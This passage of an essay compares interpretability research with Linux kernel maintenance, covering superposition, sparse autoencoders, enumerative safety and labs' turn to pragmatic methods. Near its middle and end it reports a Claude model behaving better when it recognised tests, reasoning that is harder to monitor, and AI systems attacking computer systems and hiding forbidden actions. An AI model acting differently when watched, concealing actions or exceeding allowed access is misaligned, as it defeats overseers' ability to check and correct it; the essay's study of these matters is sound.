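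The leading explanation for the puzzling neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by having many features share the same neurons. Suppose three features, A, B and C, share two neurons. Each feature produces its own pattern of activity, shown in the first three rows below. We can read a feature's strength by multiplying each neuron's activity by its activity in that feature's pattern, adding the results, and treating a negative total as zero.

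| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. When A and B occur together, both readings fall to half their proper strength. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would find that all three features affect it, and might conclude that it has no specific function.

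Researchers separate the features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to approximate the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* calls the choice of list length a "knob", since a short list gives a coarse view of the model and a long one a finer view. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic made lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it.

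In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described superposition in InceptionV1, argued that they had misread the evidence (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most, but they stood for broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

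Cammarata found something similar in language models. An early audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job, when positive and negative activity were counted separately. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata couldn't yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. Some jobs that seemed unrelated had an understandable history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

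Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. Other researchers were less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (Newsroom America, 2026). Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone can explain at under 0.01 per cent.

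Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent are less contradictory than they look. Knowing what makes a neuron active is like knowing a variable's name. Good variable names help a reverse engineer a great deal, but they don't show what the program does with the variables.

### The argument from precedent

The case for understanding a model part by part goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody understands the whole of Linux.
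2. People can still maintain it, because different people understand different parts and have reason to trust each other about the rest.
3. A frontier AI model is also too large for one person to understand.
4. So people may be able to understand a frontier model in the same divided way.

Olah compares networks with programs, not with the organisations that maintain programs, so this argument goes further than his.

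The kernel's 41.6 million lines have no succinct explanation, but if Hardwig was right about how experts depend on each other, an explanation can be useful even when no one person could follow all of it. This answers a common objection to interpretability, made in AI Frontiers, that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model succinctly enough for humans to grasp.

The kernel has several advantages that make this possible, though, and a trained model has only some of them.

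Kernel developers choose the boundaries between parts of the code, such as where one file system ends and another begins. A model's designers choose how many layers and neurons it has, but training determines what each of them does. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that training goes directly from an objective to parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle". Researchers can draw boundaries within a trained model, but they have no designer's plan to check them against.

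The maintenance staff Robillard interviewed could usually work out what their code did, but sometimes only its designer knew whether it was meant to do that. No human wrote a neural network's parts, and often no human could have. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah noted that networks do things, such as classifying images, that people don't know how to program directly. An AI company can say whether a model's overall behaviour is intended, because it decides how it wants the model to behave, but the same question about a single feature may have no answer.

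**Interfaces.** A file system has to offer certain operations, and other code can use them without knowing how they work. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer reads from the same long list of numbers and adds its results to it, where all later layers can use them. This resembles the design Parnas rejected, in which every module worked on the same tables, except that nobody has documented the transformer's list. The shared list also complicates experiments, because if researchers switch off one part, other parts may partly compensate and hide what the first part did. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists this "self-repair" among the obstacles to fully reverse engineering a network.

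An AI model is easier to test than the kernel. Researchers can run it as often as they like, record the activity of every neuron and change any of it, whereas testing a kernel fix can require a rare circuit board. But a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was good at recognising them. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Ordinary software behaves differently under test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did with the emissions controls in its diesel cars.

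An AI company could already write a MAINTAINERS file for a model, listing a person for each group of features. Like the kernel's file, it would record who is responsible for each part, not who understands it. The people listed wouldn't have learned their features by building them. Much of the file could also be useless for the next model, because training from scratch produces an entirely new set of parameters, whereas a new kernel release keeps most of the old code.

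Smaller updates to a model are more promising targets for interpretability. Fine-tuning is extra training after the main training, and Google DeepMind counts working out what a model learned from it as one of the field's successes. This is the nearest equivalent to reviewing a patch, although fine-tuning can change every parameter slightly, whereas a patch lists every line it changes.

### How many maintainers a model would need

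The average driver maintainer in Zhou and colleagues' study looked after 25.4 files. If a feature needed as much attention as a file, Templeton and colleagues' longest list would need:

34,000,000 ÷ 25.4 ≈ 1.34 million people

About 2,000 people contribute to each kernel release. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, estimated that hundreds of people work on mechanistic interpretability.

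The answer depends heavily on what counts as a part. About 65 per cent of the features on the longest list never became active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), so the useful list was much shorter. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

| What counts as a part | Number | People needed |
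|---|---|---|
| Neurons in Qwen3-32B | 1.6 million | 65,000 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet features active in the sample | 12 million | 470,000 |
| All features on the longest list | 34 million | 1.34 million |
| Amodei's estimate for a small model | 1 billion | 39 million |

None of these would be a sensible staffing plan, because features aren't much like files. A programmer puts related code in one file, but the number of features depends on a setting that researchers choose. In Olah's comparison, a feature corresponds to a variable, and the kernel doesn't have a maintainer for every variable. Anyone can grasp a Golden Gate Bridge feature in a minute, while a driver may take months to learn. But learning all of a driver's files lets someone explain how it operates a device, whereas a person who has learned 25 features might not be able to explain anything the model does.

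AI can also do most of the labelling. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. Having people spend a minute checking each of 34 million labels would then take about 567,000 hours, or a year's work for 315 people, which a large AI company could afford.

Accuracy is a harder problem. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, puts the accuracy of automated labels at 90 per cent. If that applied to the whole list, 3.4 million labels would be wrong and nobody would know which. Some features may have no correct label, since *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that not everything an autoencoder finds is interpretable.

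### Judging a change and ruling out a danger

A few million wrong labels matter a great deal for enumerative safety, the idea of showing a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. They may not matter to a researcher who wants to know why a model keeps mentioning a bridge. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed enumerative safety in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and thought that being able to go through every feature would help. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treated superposition as the obstacle to remove before tackling the size of the largest models.

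Enumerative safety works only if the list of features is complete, its labels reveal every danger, and harmless features cannot combine into something dangerous.

Kernel maintainers seldom have to establish anything like this. When Jonathan Cameron accepted the accelerometer patches, he needed good reason to think that the new chip would work and the old one would keep working. If he was wrong, a user could report the fault and someone could fix it. Nobody has shown that the kernel is free of dangerous code, and the large number of fixes in 2026 shows that it contains plenty.

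So even if a model had all the kernel's advantages, Linux would only give us reason to think that people could investigate and repair it in pieces, not that they could rule out every danger in advance. This limit matters more if one failure could do irreversible harm before anyone had time to report it.

Checking a sample of features wouldn't help much either. If one feature in a million were dangerous, the list of 34 million would contain 34 of them, and a random check of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent chance of including even one. If AI had labelled the whole list with 90 per cent accuracy, three or four of the 34 would probably be mislabelled.

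The list of features may also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even on the longest list. The model could likewise contain knowledge of how to do something harmful without a matching feature on the list.

Combinations of features are the hardest part to understand. A list of 34 million features has about 578 trillion possible pairs. Most will never matter. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, which gives at most about 45,000 pairs. Researchers could study those for one sentence, but a different sentence would produce different pairs. A model could combine features for pesticides, kitchen equipment and step-by-step instructions, each harmless alone, to explain how to poison someone.

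The kernel has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Repositories that each build correctly alone can still fail to build when linux-next combines them, though developers can at least see that the build failed. This difficulty is also why researchers measure congruence.

Researchers can use features more modestly by searching for a danger they already have in mind. If they find a feature for deceiving users, and suppressing it makes the model more honest, they have learned something important. They learn less from finding nothing, because the danger may still be there, just as someone may understand a file without appearing in its commit history.

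### How much researchers can explain

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, is among the most detailed methods for explaining how features work together. Researchers replace parts of a language model with features and trace which ones influenced each other as the model produced its answer. For example, they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

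*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. Anthropic said at the time that the method captured only part of the model's computation, and that understanding the results took a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A maintainer with a comparable understanding of a driver could explain what it did on about one in four individual occasions.

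Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since described a better way to read which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary, like something a colleague might mention at a lab meeting.

An autoencoder only approximates the model's activity, so part of that activity also remains unexplained. One way to measure the error is to put the approximation back into the model and see how well the model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that after this substitution at a single layer, a model usually did no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, as much computation. Tracing a circuit requires substitutions at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind still thought the error was significant,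 with "no signs of going away". The error may be mostly noise, or it may contain something important that nobody has found.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, divides reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. It identifies unsolved problems in all three. Kernel developers have usually already split the code into parts before anyone new has to learn it.

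AI agents could speed up all of this work. Google DeepMind reports that some investigations have become systematic enough for agents to carry out. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave an agent a model they had trained to misbehave and asked it to find the underlying cause. It succeeded about 13 per cent of the time by itself, and about 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Agents have become much more capable since then, so they would probably succeed much more often now.

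Large numbers of agents would largely solve the staffing problem, but people would still need good reasons to trust the agents' reports. Kernel maintainers learn whom to trust by working together for years and seeing whose code breaks. An agent's wrong explanation of a feature may never break anything, and agents based on the same model could all make the same mistake.

### Why two leading teams changed direction

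Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. It said it would instead work on more immediate safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped with specific tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

The team had worked on autoencoders for much of 2024, judging them mostly by how closely they approximated a model's activity with only a few features. Looking back, it couldn't say how much a slightly smaller error mattered. It had also predicted that classifiers built from features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. But for Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the best method was the much simpler one of comparing the model's activity on a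 single pair of contrasting prompts.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to understand enough of the complications to give the robust guarantees some people want.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe models at different levels of detail.

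Developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so Anthropic needs people who can investigate what a model was "thinking" at the time.

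An investigation like that resembles a kernel bug report. It starts with a particular failure, and the researchers can test a suspected cause by changing the model's activity and running it again, without understanding every other part of the model. Linux is an encouraging precedent for this kind of work, while both teams now give less priority to guaranteeing that nothing dangerous exists anywhere.

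Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than about whether complete understanding is possible. Google DeepMind's are a more direct criticism, because the team says progress towards complete understanding has been disappointing.

### The case for continuing with full reverse engineering

Google DeepMind doesn't think more ambitious interpretability work should stop, and accepts that it might succeed with enough time and investment. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that reports of the death of ambitious interpretability "have been greatly exaggerated" and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits.

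Gao's main example is a method for training networks that are easier to understand from the start. Researchers force most of the parameters to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They trained a small model this way on computer code and found that it closed a quotation using a handful of components, which detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied the right kind to the end. This gives a model something closer to the boundaries that kernel developers choose. But these networks need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.

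Cammarata's approach would avoid the autoencoder's approximation error, because researchers would study the original neurons directly. If Cammarata is right, the field has spent years trying to untangle networks that weren't tangled. Even then, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent in Qwen3-32B would come to between 65,000 and 130,000 cases, too many to ignore in a safety argument that depends on checking everything.

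Other critics think the pragmatic approach will reward the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods will have to compete with simpler ones that don't look inside the model. The methods that survive will then be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the practical benefits of their theories, and might never have started if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

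Critics of the pragmatic turn are right that a method can suppress a behaviour without explaining it. But they still need evidence that anything larger than a toy model can be completely explained. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a set of tiny networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that Hilton's group believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The group failed to reach the same understanding of one with 432, despite substantial effort.

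Hilton uses a demanding standard of understanding, and thinks the ambitious side of the field has put too little effort into fully explaining slightly complex models, compared with partly explaining enormous ones. Completely explaining the 432-parameter network would teach us almost nothing about what a frontier model has learned, but it would cover everything the small network does, including how its parts interact. Enumerative safety would require an equally complete explanation of a network billions of times larger.
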